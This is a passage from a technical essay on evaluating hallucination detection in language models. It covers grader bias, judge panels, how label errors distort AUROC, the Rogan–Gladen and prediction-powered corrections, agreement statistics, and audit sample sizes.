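The disagreements went in both directions. The judge rejected a journal citation because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. It also accepted a claim that a trademark ruling had set out a general rule about puns, though the reviewer thought the claim went beyond the court's opinion. Fan and colleagues don't count the errors in each direction, so we don't know whether the judge was stricter or more lenient than the reviewer overall, or by how much.

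Errors that vary by model could matter more. In the February 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a hallucination rate of 30.2% and GPT-5.2-thinking averaged 38.2%, both with web search. On research questions, the sources did not support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models' choice of sources explains this difference. Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models couldn't open.

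Papers may also be harder for the judge to check. It reads PDFs, but a 1,500-word selection can easily omit the sentence that supports a claim. Some of the gap could therefore be the judge's error, and people would have to check equal samples from both models to measure how much. The judge comes from OpenAI and gave Claude the better score, so it shows no obvious preference for its own family. It could still have one if Claude's true lead is larger than the scores show.

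Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with web search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned. They were right to, since any score would have depended on the broken links.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its graders

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes two search-based graders. The first, an unnamed model with web access, looked for errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. By its labels, the share of claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for the older model o3, and 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o.

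People independently checked claims this grader had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. This is plausible, since Cecil and Freedman's reviewers confirmed most of the errors that GPT-5 found and the first annotators missed. But the card doesn't give the number of claims, the direction of the disagreements or the procedure for inspecting them.

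It also doesn't report how many claims the people judged correct, which makes the 75% agreement hard to interpret. If they had judged 90% correct, a grader that flagged nothing would have agreed with them on 90%. The signed difference could be anywhere from zero, if the disagreements were evenly split, to 25 points, if the grader flagged every disputed claim.

A grader that was equally strict with both models would not create the 65% reduction. If one model's true error rate is 10% and another's is 3%, the true reduction is 70%. A grader that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct claims would produce rates of 13.5% and 7.6%, a reduction of only 44%. To exaggerate the improvement, the grader would have to treat the two models' answers differently, for example by wrongly flagging correct claims more often in o3's answers. Ruling this out would require the grader's error rates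 on each model's answers, which the card doesn't give.

The second grader was o3, which OpenAI used for public prompts from LongFact and FActScore, a set of requests for biographies. OpenAI used one prompt to have o3 list the claims in an answer, and another to have it check them in groups of ten, with up to three searches per claim, and label each one true, false or unsure. The "unsure" option helps keep o3 from treating missing evidence as disproof, although OpenAI doesn't specify in the card how these labels affect the error rate.

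o3 also graded its own answers here. By its labels, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 did. In OpenAI's chart of results without browsing, the bars appear to show rates of 1.1% to 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.9% to 24.2% for o3. A preference for its own answers would have helped o3, so it can't explain the improvement. The 75% agreement figure belongs to the other grader, and the card reports no human check of o3's labels.

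The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA, where the grader compares short answers with stored ones. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 40%, compared with 46% for o3, a relative reduction of 13%. Both the questions and the graders differ, so the contrast doesn't isolate the grader's effect. But depending on which result from the same document is used, "GPT-5 hallucinates less than o3" can mean a reduction of 13%, 65% or more than 80%.

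OpenAI's later results can't simply be read as a continuation of these. In an addendum on sensitive conversations, OpenAI reports hallucinations using SimpleQA but refers readers to the original card for newer evaluations. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the April 2026 system card, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI tested the model on real conversations in which users had flagged hallucinations, and that its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. Thezvi points out that this choice of conversations gives any new model a small advantage, because the old model had already failed on them. An unbiased grader would not remove that advantage.

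Scores for the same model can also change between documents. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its comparison values come from recent versions of older models and may differ from values in previous cards. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench values because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. Rerunning those evaluations with the same settings would have repeated the error. A reader comparing two scores therefore needs the date and version of each.

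### Giving the judge human examples

Vectara's public hallucination leaderboard originally used the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a small classifier that compares a summary with its source. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested HHEM against a new method, FaithJudge. In FaithJudge, a model judge grades a new summary with the help of other summaries of the same article, in which human annotators have marked the errors.

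FaithBench suits this test because it has ten annotated summaries of each article. The judge received nine and graded the tenth. With the "benign" and "questionable" summaries excluded, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% using OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.6% when it assessed whole summaries and 66.7% when it assessed their claims separately.

The comparison puts HHEM at a disadvantage, because FaithBench used it to select articles on which detectors disagreed. On three other datasets, HHEM's balanced accuracy on whole summaries was 64% to 77%. The more informative comparison is with o3-mini itself, which scored 63% to 69% on FaithBench when prompted without annotated examples. The examples therefore account for much of FaithJudge's advantage.

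FaithJudge's lean depends on which human classes count as hallucinations. It flagged 421 of the 750 summaries, or 56.1%:

| Human classes counted as hallucinated | Human rate | FaithJudge's difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 52.8% | +3.3 |
| Unwanted and questionable | 61.7% | −5.6 |
| Unwanted, questionable and benign | 72.9% | −16.8 |

FaithJudge is slightly too strict if only unwanted text counts as hallucination, but far too lenient if benign additions count too. It missed 74 of the 396 summaries labeled unwanted and flagged 27 of the 203 labeled consistent.

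The method can grade new models, but only on articles that people have already annotated. It can also lead the judge to accept errors that the annotators regularly missed, and testing the judge against the same annotators' labels would not reveal this.

### What a panel of judges can fix

Using judges from several companies is the usual remedy for family preference. A simple model shows what it does. When judge j grades model m's answers, the observed hallucination rate is roughly

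R_jm = h_m + b_m + s_j − p_jm + e_jm,

where h_m is the true rate, b_m is the error that every judge makes on that model's answers, s_j is the judge's own strictness, p_jm is any leniency towards its own family and e_jm is random error. Averaging over more judges shrinks the random error. It also turns the strictness terms into one constant, provided that the same judges grade every model. The shared error b_m stays exactly as it was.

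Averaging judges from different companies cancels family preference only among those companies' models. The first version of FACTS Grounding averaged one judge each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If each judge favours its own family by 2 points, those companies' models all gain two-thirds of a point, and models from other companies gain nothing. The December 2025 version dropped the Anthropic judge and kept one each from Google and OpenAI. If the newer judges have the same preference, Google's and OpenAI's models now have a one-point advantage over Anthropic's. This is small but could change the order of models with close scores.

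On the January 2025 validation set, the panel's three judges passed 45% of ungrounded responses on average, and averaging their scores does not lower that rate. Majority voting would lower it only to about 42%, even if the judges' errors were independent, because two of the three judges each missed about half of the ungrounded responses.

Judges' errors are rarely independent. Tamber and colleagues took a majority vote of three FaithJudge models, Qwen-2.5-72B (73.2% balanced accuracy), Llama-3.3-70B (77.5%) and GPT-4o (79.5%). If their errors had been independent, and each judge equally accurate on both classes, the vote would have reached about 86%. It reached 80.7%, barely better than GPT-4o alone, which suggests that the three often made the same mistakes. Adding o3-mini to the panel gave 80.2%, below the 84.0% that o3-mini scored by itself, since weaker judges can outvote a better one.

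The rule for combining judges' verdicts can also introduce bias. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, a response counted as evasive only if all three judges agreed. The published error rates suggest that the judges individually missed 63%, 74% and 81% of evasive responses in a test set, so the panel could catch at most 19% of them. Counting a response as evasive if any judge flagged it would have caught more, but also produced more false alarms.

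For short answers, a panel of judges may add little. The FACTS team compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sole judge for its Parametric questions, with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and both ranked the models in the same order. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro led with an accuracy of 76.4%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 63.2%. The unchanged ranking is evidence that their lead isn't due to the Gemini judge favouring Gemini models.

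However, it doesn't test the stored answers, which all three judges on the panel rely on. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search drafted these answers, and three people then verified each one.

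## Calculating how label errors distort detection scores

With a grader's measured error rates, one can calculate how much its labels change a detector's AUROC or a model's hallucination rate. For AUROC, the error rates are enough only if the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores.

### Label errors unrelated to the scores

Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of "hallucinated" labels that are right, and NPV (negative predictive value) the share of "correct" labels that are right. Let A be the detector's true AUROC. The observed AUROC comes from pairs with one item from each labelled group, and because some labels are wrong, there are four kinds of pair:

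| Item labelled hallucinated is really | Item labelled correct is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| hallucinated | correct | PPV · NPV | A |
| hallucinated | hallucinated | PPV · (1 − NPV) | ½ |
| correct | correct | (1 − PPV) · NPV | ½ |
| correct | hallucinated | (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV) | 1 − A |

The last column assumes that label errors are unrelated to the scores within each true class. Among false claims, for example, the detector's scores must be distributed in the same way for those the grader missed as for those it caught. Multiplying the last two columns, adding the rows and subtracting 0.5 gives

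observed AUROC − 0.5 = (A − 0.5)(PPV + NPV − 1).

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this relation for binary labels in general in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. Santilli and colleagues derive an equivalent relation for uncertainty-based detectors, but they call the two shares "TPR" and "TNR". Those names usually refer to a grader's recall and its recall on correct items, but putting a grader's recall into their formula gives the wrong answer.

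When GPT-5.4 labeled the 300 Llama-3-8B answers with the faithfulness prompt, 133 of its 243 "hallucinated" labels and 56 of its 57 "correct" labels matched the human's, so PPV + NPV − 1 is 0.53. If the human labels are right and GPT-5.4's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.76 on these labels. With the correctness prompt, PPV + NPV − 1 is 0.78 and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.89.

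The gap between two detectors shrinks by the same factor. A true difference of 10 points would appear as about 5 with the first set of labels and 8 with the second. The better detector should still score higher on average if PPV + NPV is above 1, but it takes more answers to be sure which one is better.

### A ceiling that published scores exceed

The audit of the public LongFact++ labels gives a recall and a false-positive rate, and turning these into PPV and NPV requires the share of claims that are false. Let p be that true share, q the share that the grader labels hallucinated, TPR the grader's recall and FPR its false-positive rate. In these symbols, the formula for an observed hallucination rate is

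q = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR,

PPV = p · TPR/q, and NPV = (1 − p)(1 − FPR)/(1 − q).

In the test with planted errors, TPR was 80.6% and FPR was 15.8%. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are false. A grader with these rates flags 161 of the false claims and 126 of the 800 true ones, so its PPV is 161/287, or 0.56. It passes 39 false claims and 674 true ones, so its NPV is 674/713, or 0.95. The multiplier is 0.51, and a perfect detector would score about 0.75. Its score would be highest if 48% of claims were false, but would still be only about 0.82.

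Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that labelling errors "create a performance ceiling", but their stronger probes' scores of 0.87 to 0.90 on LongFact exceed the ceiling that their audit rates imply. If 20% of claims are false, solving the formula for A with an observed score of 0.90 gives a true AUROC of 1.29, which is impossible because AUROC cannot exceed 1.

Part of the conflict comes from the misses. Claude never extracted the errors it missed, so they don't enter the AUROC, and false alarms are the only known label errors. Setting TPR to 1 gives a higher ceiling:

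| True share of false claims | Ceiling with misses labelled correct | Ceiling with misses left out |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.95 |

On the more generous assumption, a perfect detector could reach an AUROC of 0.87 if 31% of the extracted spans were false, and 0.90 if 39% were. Claude would then have labelled 42% or 48% of the spans as hallucinated, respectively, which anyone can check by counting the labels. No one expects these probes to be perfect, though, and one with a true AUROC of 0.95 would need 56% of the spans to be false to score 0.90.

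If the share of false spans is lower than this, the audit rates may not carry over to natural text, where Claude might raise fewer false alarms than it did on the reworded Wikipedia passages. Or the probe may share Claude's errors, such as false alarms about obscure facts. With 20% of spans false, a perfect detector would score 0.90 if it ranked a wrongly flagged true claim above an accepted one 74% of the time, instead of the 50% assumed in the formula.

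To tell the explanations apart, people would have to label a random sample of the test spans against evidence, without seeing Claude's labels or the probe's scores. Comparing their labels with Claude's would give PPV and NPV on natural text directly. If the multiplier is 0.9 or more, the planted-error rates were too pessimistic. The same sample can be used to test for shared errors by calculating, among only the spans that people found to be true, how often the probe scores a span that Claude flagged above one that Claude accepted. A result near 0.5 fits the formula's assumption, while 0.7 would mean that the probe and Claude tend to raise the same false alarms.

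A thousand spans would probably be enough. If 800 were true and Claude had flagged 126 of them, the margin of error on the second result would be about ±0.05. It would be somewhat larger in practice because claims from the same answer are related. The same human labels can also be used to calculate the probe's AUROC without Claude, although less precisely than with the full test set.

### How shared errors can reverse two detectors

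Suppose a search-based grader labels ten claims, four of them false. It accepts one false claim because many websites repeat it, and rejects one true claim because it is too obscure to confirm. Detector X is good at finding false claims. Detector Y mostly responds to how unfamiliar a claim is. All the numbers are invented:

| Claim | Truth | Label | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
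| 1 | false | hallucinated | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | false | hallucinated | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | false | hallucinated | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 (common myth) | false | correct | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 5 (obscure fact) | true | hallucinated | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 6 | true | correct | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 7 | true | correct | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | true | correct | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9 | true | correct | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10 | true | correct | 0.20 | 0.10 |

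There are 24 pairs, each with one false and one true claim. X orders 23 of them correctly and Y orders 16, so their true AUROCs are 0.96 and 0.67. When scored against the grader's labels, X drops to 0.67 because it correctly ranks the myth high and the obscure fact low, while the grader labeled both wrongly. Y makes the same two mistakes as the grader, so its AUROC rises to 0.96.

Here PPV is 3/4 and NPV is 5/6. If the two errors had been unrelated to the scores, the formula would give expected AUROCs of 0.77 for X and 0.60 for Y, so X, the better detector, would still rank first. The errors can't be detected from the hallucination rate, which is 40% with or without them.

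### Measured effects on TRIVIA+

The TRIVIA+ benchmark has several sets of labels for the same answers, so it can be used to see shared errors in real data. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues collected 3,224 answers from three models, each with a source text to answer from (*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, 2026). The sources average 9,300 characters and the longest has 94,000, which makes the answers hard to check. The labels measure faithfulness to the source.

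Annotators labelled each sentence. In the first round, two people labelled every item, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. For the other two-thirds of the data, the researchers removed several weak annotators and had three people label each item. They gave each sentence its majority label and each answer the strictest label among its sentences. This classified 1,123 answers (35%) as unfaithful.

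These "clean" labels also contain errors. At the end of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. On items with three independent votes, agreement was 0.46 by Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two annotators.

Chen and colleagues also supply four noisy sets:

- Model-made labels come from a commercial language model prompted as a judge.
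- "Dissenting worker" labels replace the final labels with those of one or more randomly chosen annotators wherever these differ.
- "Dissenting label" labels replace randomly chosen final labels with a label from someone who disagreed.
- Random flips reverse labels without regard to the item.

The paper gives a noise level of 15% for every set, but the judge matched the clean labels on only 74.9% of answers in the first set, which implies a noise level of about 25% for that set.

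They then scored fixed detectors against each set. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other sampled answers. The "judge with examples" is a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whose prompt includes three answers that had been misclassified, and the last detector is a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on clean labels. Each cell gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, followed by accuracy:

| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Judge with examples | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
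|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.675 / 0.757 | 0.692 / 0.738 | 0.663 / 0.727 |
| Model-made | 0.763 / 0.747 | 0.929 / 0.930 | 0.708 / 0.685 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.678 / 0.710 | 0.682 / 0.716 | 0.664 / 0.716 |
| Dissenting label | 0.644 / 0.692 | 0.636 / 0.684 | 0.612 / 0.665 |
| Random flips | 0.611 / 0.578 | 0.613 / 0.656 | 0.620 / 0.605 |

On the model-made labels, the judge with examples appears to be right 93% of the time. A detector that matched every clean label would agree with the model-made labels on only about 75% of answers, or 85% if the noise level is 15%. The judge can beat a perfect detector only by repeating the labeller's mistakes, which is unsurprising because the same basic prompt produced the labels. The accuracy ranking also changes, since SelfCheckGPT leads the judge by 2 points with clean labels but trails it by 18 with model-made ones.

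The fine-tuned model's F1 rises on the model-made labels while its accuracy falls. Based on the published error rates, the judge labels about 47% of answers as hallucinated, compared with 35% in the clean set, and F1 tends to rise when more answers are labeled positive. A higher F1 is therefore weak evidence that the model and the judge make the same errors, unless accuracy or AUROC also rises.

Random flips behave much as the arithmetic predicts. If 15% of labels flip at random, a detector with an accuracy of 0.738 should score 0.738 × 0.85 + 0.262 × 0.15 = 0.667, and the judge with examples scored 0.656. The labels based on dissent reduced its accuracy less from the same nominal amount of noise, particularly in the "dissenting worker" set. Chen and colleagues suggest that people dissent on hard items, where the detectors were making mistakes anyway. (SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model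 don't fit the calculation for random flips, because the researchers chose new thresholds for them on each set of test labels.)

Errors in training labels had smaller effects. When the researchers trained the Mistral model on noisy labels and tested it on clean ones, F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. Adding noisy examples to a judge's prompt changed its F1 by less than a point. For training, the researchers reported no significant difference between random noise and noise that depends on the item, and random flips produced the lowest of the four F1 scores. These results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that item-dependent noise, unlike random noise, significantly hinders detection.

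Random errors in training labels should, in theory, do limited harm. Menon and colleagues show that if the errors within each class are unrelated to the items' content, the detector with the best AUROC on the noisy labels also has the best AUROC on the true ones. However, finding that detector takes more training data when the labels are noisy, and *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that the guarantee doesn't hold for many common training objectives. The result also doesn't cover labels from a judge that systematically rejects obscure facts.

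### Correcting a hallucination rate

Solving the equation for q to find p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction in the same symbols:

p = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Suppose a grader with the audit rates above labels 30% of claims as hallucinated. The corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.158)/(0.806 − 0.158) = 0.142/0.648, or about 22%. This assumes both rates apply to the same fixed list of claims. For the extracted spans alone, with TPR set to 1, the corrected rate would be 17%.

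The audit has its own sampling error, which widens the interval around the corrected rate. With n claims labelled by the grader, and separate audits of m₁ false and m₀ true claims, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + p² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀]/(TPR − FPR)².

For 10,000 labelled claims, this gives:

| Audit | 95% interval for the corrected rate |
|---|---|
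| error rates known exactly | 20.5% to 23.3% |
| 1,000 false and 1,000 true claims | 18.7% to 25.1% |
| 100 false and 100 true claims | 12.8% to 31.0% |

With the smallest audit, labelling a million more claims would barely narrow the interval. Most of the uncertainty comes from FPR because most claims are true, so auditing more true claims is the best use of extra effort.

This interval also doesn't account for an audit done on the wrong kind of text. If the grader's false-positive rate on natural answers were 25% instead of 15.8%, the corrected rate for the same 30% would be 9%. If it were 5%, the corrected rate would be 33%. Both figures are outside the interval from the larger audit, so rates from planted errors are a weak basis for correcting results on natural text. Using one pair of error rates for several models carries the same risk if the grader's error rates differ between them.

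The correction can also give impossible values. With these rates, a labelled rate of 12% becomes a corrected rate of −6%. Sampling error may produce a negative value when the true rate is close to zero, but a clearly negative one is a sign that the audit rates don't apply, and setting it to zero hides the problem.

A third failure occurs when TPR is close to FPR, because dividing by the small difference between them magnifies every error. The entailment model that Valjakka and colleagues tested flagged 99% of hallucinated answers and 93% of correct ones. Correcting its rate would turn a one-point error in q into a 17-point error in p. If TPR equals FPR, the labels carry no information about the true rate.

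### Adding a small human sample to a judge's labels

If people can label a random sample of the same answers, researchers don't need to estimate TPR and FPR separately. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human-labeled sample to measure the judge's average error and subtracts that error from the judge's rate on the full set.

Suppose a judge labels 30% of 10,000 answers as hallucinated. People and the judge then both label another 500 answers, drawn at random from the same source. People find 110 hallucinations. The judge catches 89 of them, misses 21, and wrongly flags 62 correct answers. It therefore overstates the rate by (62 − 21)/500, or 8.2 points. Subtracting this from 30.0% gives a PPI estimate of 21.8%.

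*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this estimate is unbiased for samples of any size, but the estimate can still be imprecise. Its variance is approximately q(1 − q)/n + (d − b²)/m, where n is the number of answers that only the judge labelled, m is the number that people also labelled, d is the share of those m answers on which the judge and people disagree, and b is the judge's average error. In the example, the judge and people disagree so often that the judge's labels add almost no precision.

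A refinement called PPI++, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, tunes how much weight the judge's labels receive. The tuned estimate starts from the human rate and adjusts it for any difference between the judge's rate on the full set and on the human sample:

estimate = human rate + w · (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the human sample).

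The best weight w for a hallucination rate happens to be close to PPV + NPV − 1, the same multiplier that shrinks an AUROC. (The two are equal if the set of judge-labelled answers is very large or, as in this version, includes the human sample.) Here it is 0.53. The judge flagged 30.2% of the human sample and 30.0% of the full set, so the estimate moves only from 22.0% to 21.9%. The benefit is in the margin of error:

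| Method, using the same 500 human labels | Approximate 95% margin in points |
|---|---|
| human labels alone | ±3.6 |
| prevalence correction | ±5.2 |
| PPI without tuning | ±3.6 |
| PPI with tuning | ±3.0 |

Getting a margin of ±3.0 from human labels alone would take about 740 of them. The prevalence correction does worst because it uses the human sample only for error rates and ignores its direct evidence of how many answers were hallucinated. It is still useful when the audit isn't a random sample, for example when the auditors selected equal numbers of true and false claims.

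The better a judge agrees with people, the fewer human labels are needed for the same precision. With a very large set of judge-labelled answers, GPT-5.4's correctness labels for the Llama-3-8B answers would cut the variance by about 61%, so each human label would add as much precision as about two and a half would without the judge. Its faithfulness labels would cut the variance by only 17%. Both would give the same human rate on average, so a poorly chosen criterion makes the judge less useful here but doesn't bias the result.

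*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the PPI correction to AUROC, recall and false-positive rates, using the same form as the tuned estimate. Suppose a detector's AUROC on the human-labeled sample is 0.80 with the human labels and 0.86 with the judge's, and its AUROC on all the answers is 0.88 with the judge's labels. With a weight of 0.5, the corrected AUROC is 0.80 + 0.5 × (0.88 − 0.86) = 0.81.

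Unlike the formula for unrelated errors, this estimate remains valid if the judge and the detector share mistakes, because the human labels set its level. In the example, the judge's labels overstate the detector's score on the human sample by 6 points, and that excess cancels out of the difference. Zou and colleagues show that, in large samples, the estimate varies no more than one based on the human labels alone, provided the weight is well estimated. They tested the method on simulated data and a wine-quality dataset, so its performance on hallucination benchmarks is not yet known.

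The guarantee has conditions that a benchmark team could easily break. The judge must be fixed before anyone uses the human sample, so the team can't improve the judge's prompt on the same 500 answers. The human sample must also represent the full set, so it can't consist only of disputed answers. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, most work in this area assumes a fixed sampling scheme, although recent extensions allow earlier results to guide what people label next. Zou and colleagues adapt their estimator for human samples whose mix of items differs from the full set's.

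PPI assumes the human labels are correct. If they came from annotators like Cecil and Freedman's, who individually missed about four-fifths of the errors, PPI would count the additional errors GPT-5 found as false alarms and subtract them. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimated error rate far too low.

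## Reporting agreement, bias and dependence on the grader

Readers can test a grader for bias or correct for its errors only if the paper describes how the labels were made. Many papers leave out much of this. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, examined 64 evaluations from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged generated text for hallucinations, and checked whether each one gave ten key details:

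| Detail | Evaluations that omitted it |
|---|---|
| Quality checks, such as training or a pilot | 41 |
| Annotators' pay | 37 |
| Annotation interface | 34 |
| Agreement measure | 20 |
| Annotators' skills | 19 |
| Guidelines | 18 |
| Type of annotator | 14 |
| Number of annotators | 11 |
| Definition of hallucination | 5 |
| Type of annotation | 2 |

Only eight evaluations gave all ten. In a separate count, 27 reported no agreement result, though at least 19 of those had enough annotators to calculate one. Of the 37 that reported agreement, 20 had high agreement, 15 medium and two low. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that teams with poor agreement may have chosen not to publish it. If so, the published values make the task look easier than it is.

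In 11 cases, it was unclear what annotators compared the text with. Requiring a checklist doesn't seem to have helped much. Of 47 papers at venues that ask for the full instructions in their checklist, 14 (30%) provided no guidelines, about the same share as in the whole survey.

Nobody measured agreement between the survey's own readers either. One author read each paper and two rechecked the entries. The number of evaluations that don't identify their annotators is given as 14 in one place and 12 in another, so small differences between the survey's counts mean little.

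### What to report

Schmidtová and colleagues recommend a standard form such as HEDS, the Human Evaluation Datasheet, which only one of the surveyed papers had used. HEDS covers evaluations by people. Someone reporting a detector's score against a model judge's labels should also describe the judge:

| Item | What to give | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target criterion | unsupported or false, and as of what date | GPT-5.4 labelled 81% of one set of answers hallucinated under one criterion and 47% under the other |
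| Prompt or guidelines | the full text, with any examples | a summary can omit the rule that decides borderline answers |
| Grader version and tools | model, date, settings and search limits | a new version can change the scores even with the same prompt |
| Evidence access | what the grader saw and could look up | a grader may miss errors that its evidence doesn't cover |
| Class mapping | where undecided, partly correct and evasive answers went | one set of Gemini verdicts gives a hallucination rate of 22.9% or 34.5% |
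| Exclusions | how many items, and why | dropping disputed items can raise a detector's AUROC |
| Agreement between people | counts from before any discussion | low agreement may mean that the rule is unclear or the task is hard |
| Agreement of grader with people | counts from a random, blind sample | high agreement elsewhere may not carry over to these answers |
| Both error rates | recall and false-positive rate | GPT-5-nano matched the human hallucination rate while mislabelling 48 of 300 answers |
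| Results by generator | both error rates for each model that wrote answers | a grader can be stricter with one model than with another |
| Detector scores under two label sources | AUROC under each, on the same answers | Perplexity scored 0.852 with one grader's labels and 0.584 with another's |

The counts from Valjakka and colleagues show why it matters to report a grader's errors separately for each generator. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 9% of Gemma-2-9B's correct answers, 12% of Llama-3-8B's and 27% of Mistral-7B's. Correcting all three hallucination rates with one average false-positive rate would leave Mistral's too high and Gemma's too low.

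The two label sources should also have different weaknesses, so two word-overlap formulas or two judges from one company are a poor choice.

### Choosing an agreement statistic

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two labellers agree, can be high just because one class is rare. Three common statistics correct for chance agreement. They all have the same form as Cohen's κ but estimate chance agreement differently.

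- Cohen's κ uses each labeller's own rate of "hallucinated" labels.
- Krippendorff's α pools all the labels and uses one overall rate, with a small correction for sample size.
- Gwet's AC1, which is meant to be more stable than κ when one class dominates, takes the labellers' average rate π and sets expected agreement at 2π(1 − π) for two classes.

In this invented example, a person and a model judge label 200 answers from each of two benchmarks. They disagree on 12 answers both times:

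| | Hallucinations rare | Classes balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both say hallucinated | 4 | 94 |
| Only the person says hallucinated | 6 | 6 |
| Only the judge says hallucinated | 6 | 6 |
| Both say correct | 184 | 94 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| κ | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| α | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Judge's recall | 40% | 94% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 3% | 6% |

In the case where hallucinations are rare, each labeller calls 5% of the answers hallucinated, and the two labellers agree on 94% of the answers. Chance agreement for κ is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so κ = (0.940 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.37. Chance agreement for AC1 is only 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 = (0.940 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.93.

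The low κ is a useful warning here because the judge missed six of the ten hallucinations, although people sometimes call it a paradox and treat it as a fault in the statistic. AC1 is no such warning. It would have risen to 0.95 if the judge had called every answer correct, while κ would have fallen to 0.

κ can also fall when hallucinations are rarer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% has a κ of 0.85 if half the answers are hallucinated, but 0.61 if one in twenty is. It can therefore be misleading to compare κ across benchmarks with different hallucination rates, or to describe κ values with fixed labels such as "substantial agreement".

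Agreement statistics can diverge widely on real data. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts had 81% raw agreement but an α of only 0.05, while AC1 calculated from the same counts is 0.76. These labels might be good enough for estimating the overall error rate, but they are unreliable for testing a detector, because AUROC also requires correct items and the experts hardly ever agreed on which items were correct.

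κ is adequate when two labellers have both labelled every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) note in *AltRA-Test* that α also allows for several annotators, missing labels and ordered categories. α also falls when labellers use a class at different rates. GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels for the Llama-3-8B answers have a κ of 0.31 with the human labels but an α of only 0.21, because GPT-5.4 used the label "hallucinated" almost twice as often as the humans did. With the correctness prompt, where the rates are close, both statistics are 0.78.

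A paper with room for only one thing should print the four counts. They show the direction of the errors, which none of these statistics does, and readers can calculate all of the statistics from them.

### How many items an audit needs

The person who checked Obeso and colleagues' labels agreed with Claude on 42 of 50 spans. A Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula for small samples and shares near 0% or 100%, gives the range of agreement rates that fit this result. For a share p of n items it is

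[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))]/(1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.84 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 71% to 92%. The usual formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 74% to 94%. The difference is larger near the extremes. If all 50 labels had matched, the usual formula would give an interval of zero width at 100%, while Wilson's would start at 93%.

To plan an audit, one can solve the usual formula for n. A margin of three points at an agreement rate of 84% needs

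n = 1.96² × 0.84 × 0.16/0.03² ≈ 570 items.

A margin of five points needs about 210. Halving a margin takes four times as many items.

Estimating error rates takes a larger sample than estimating agreement, because recall depends only on the hallucinated answers. If 10% of answers are hallucinated, a random sample of 570 contains about 57 of them, and a recall of 84% would have a margin of error of nearly ten points. Reducing that to three points would take about 5,700 random answers. Auditors can save work by sampling more heavily from the answers the grader flagged, as long as they weight the results to match the full set.

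### Keeping related items together

These calculations assume that items are independent, but claims from the same answer usually aren't. Answers to the same question aren't independent either, because they share a reference answer. If that reference is wrong, the grader may mislabel all of them.

Suppose an audit has 570 claims, ten from each of 57 answers, and the correlation between grading errors within an answer is 0.2. A standard approximation is to divide the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. The 570 claims then give about as much information as 200 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from three points to about five.

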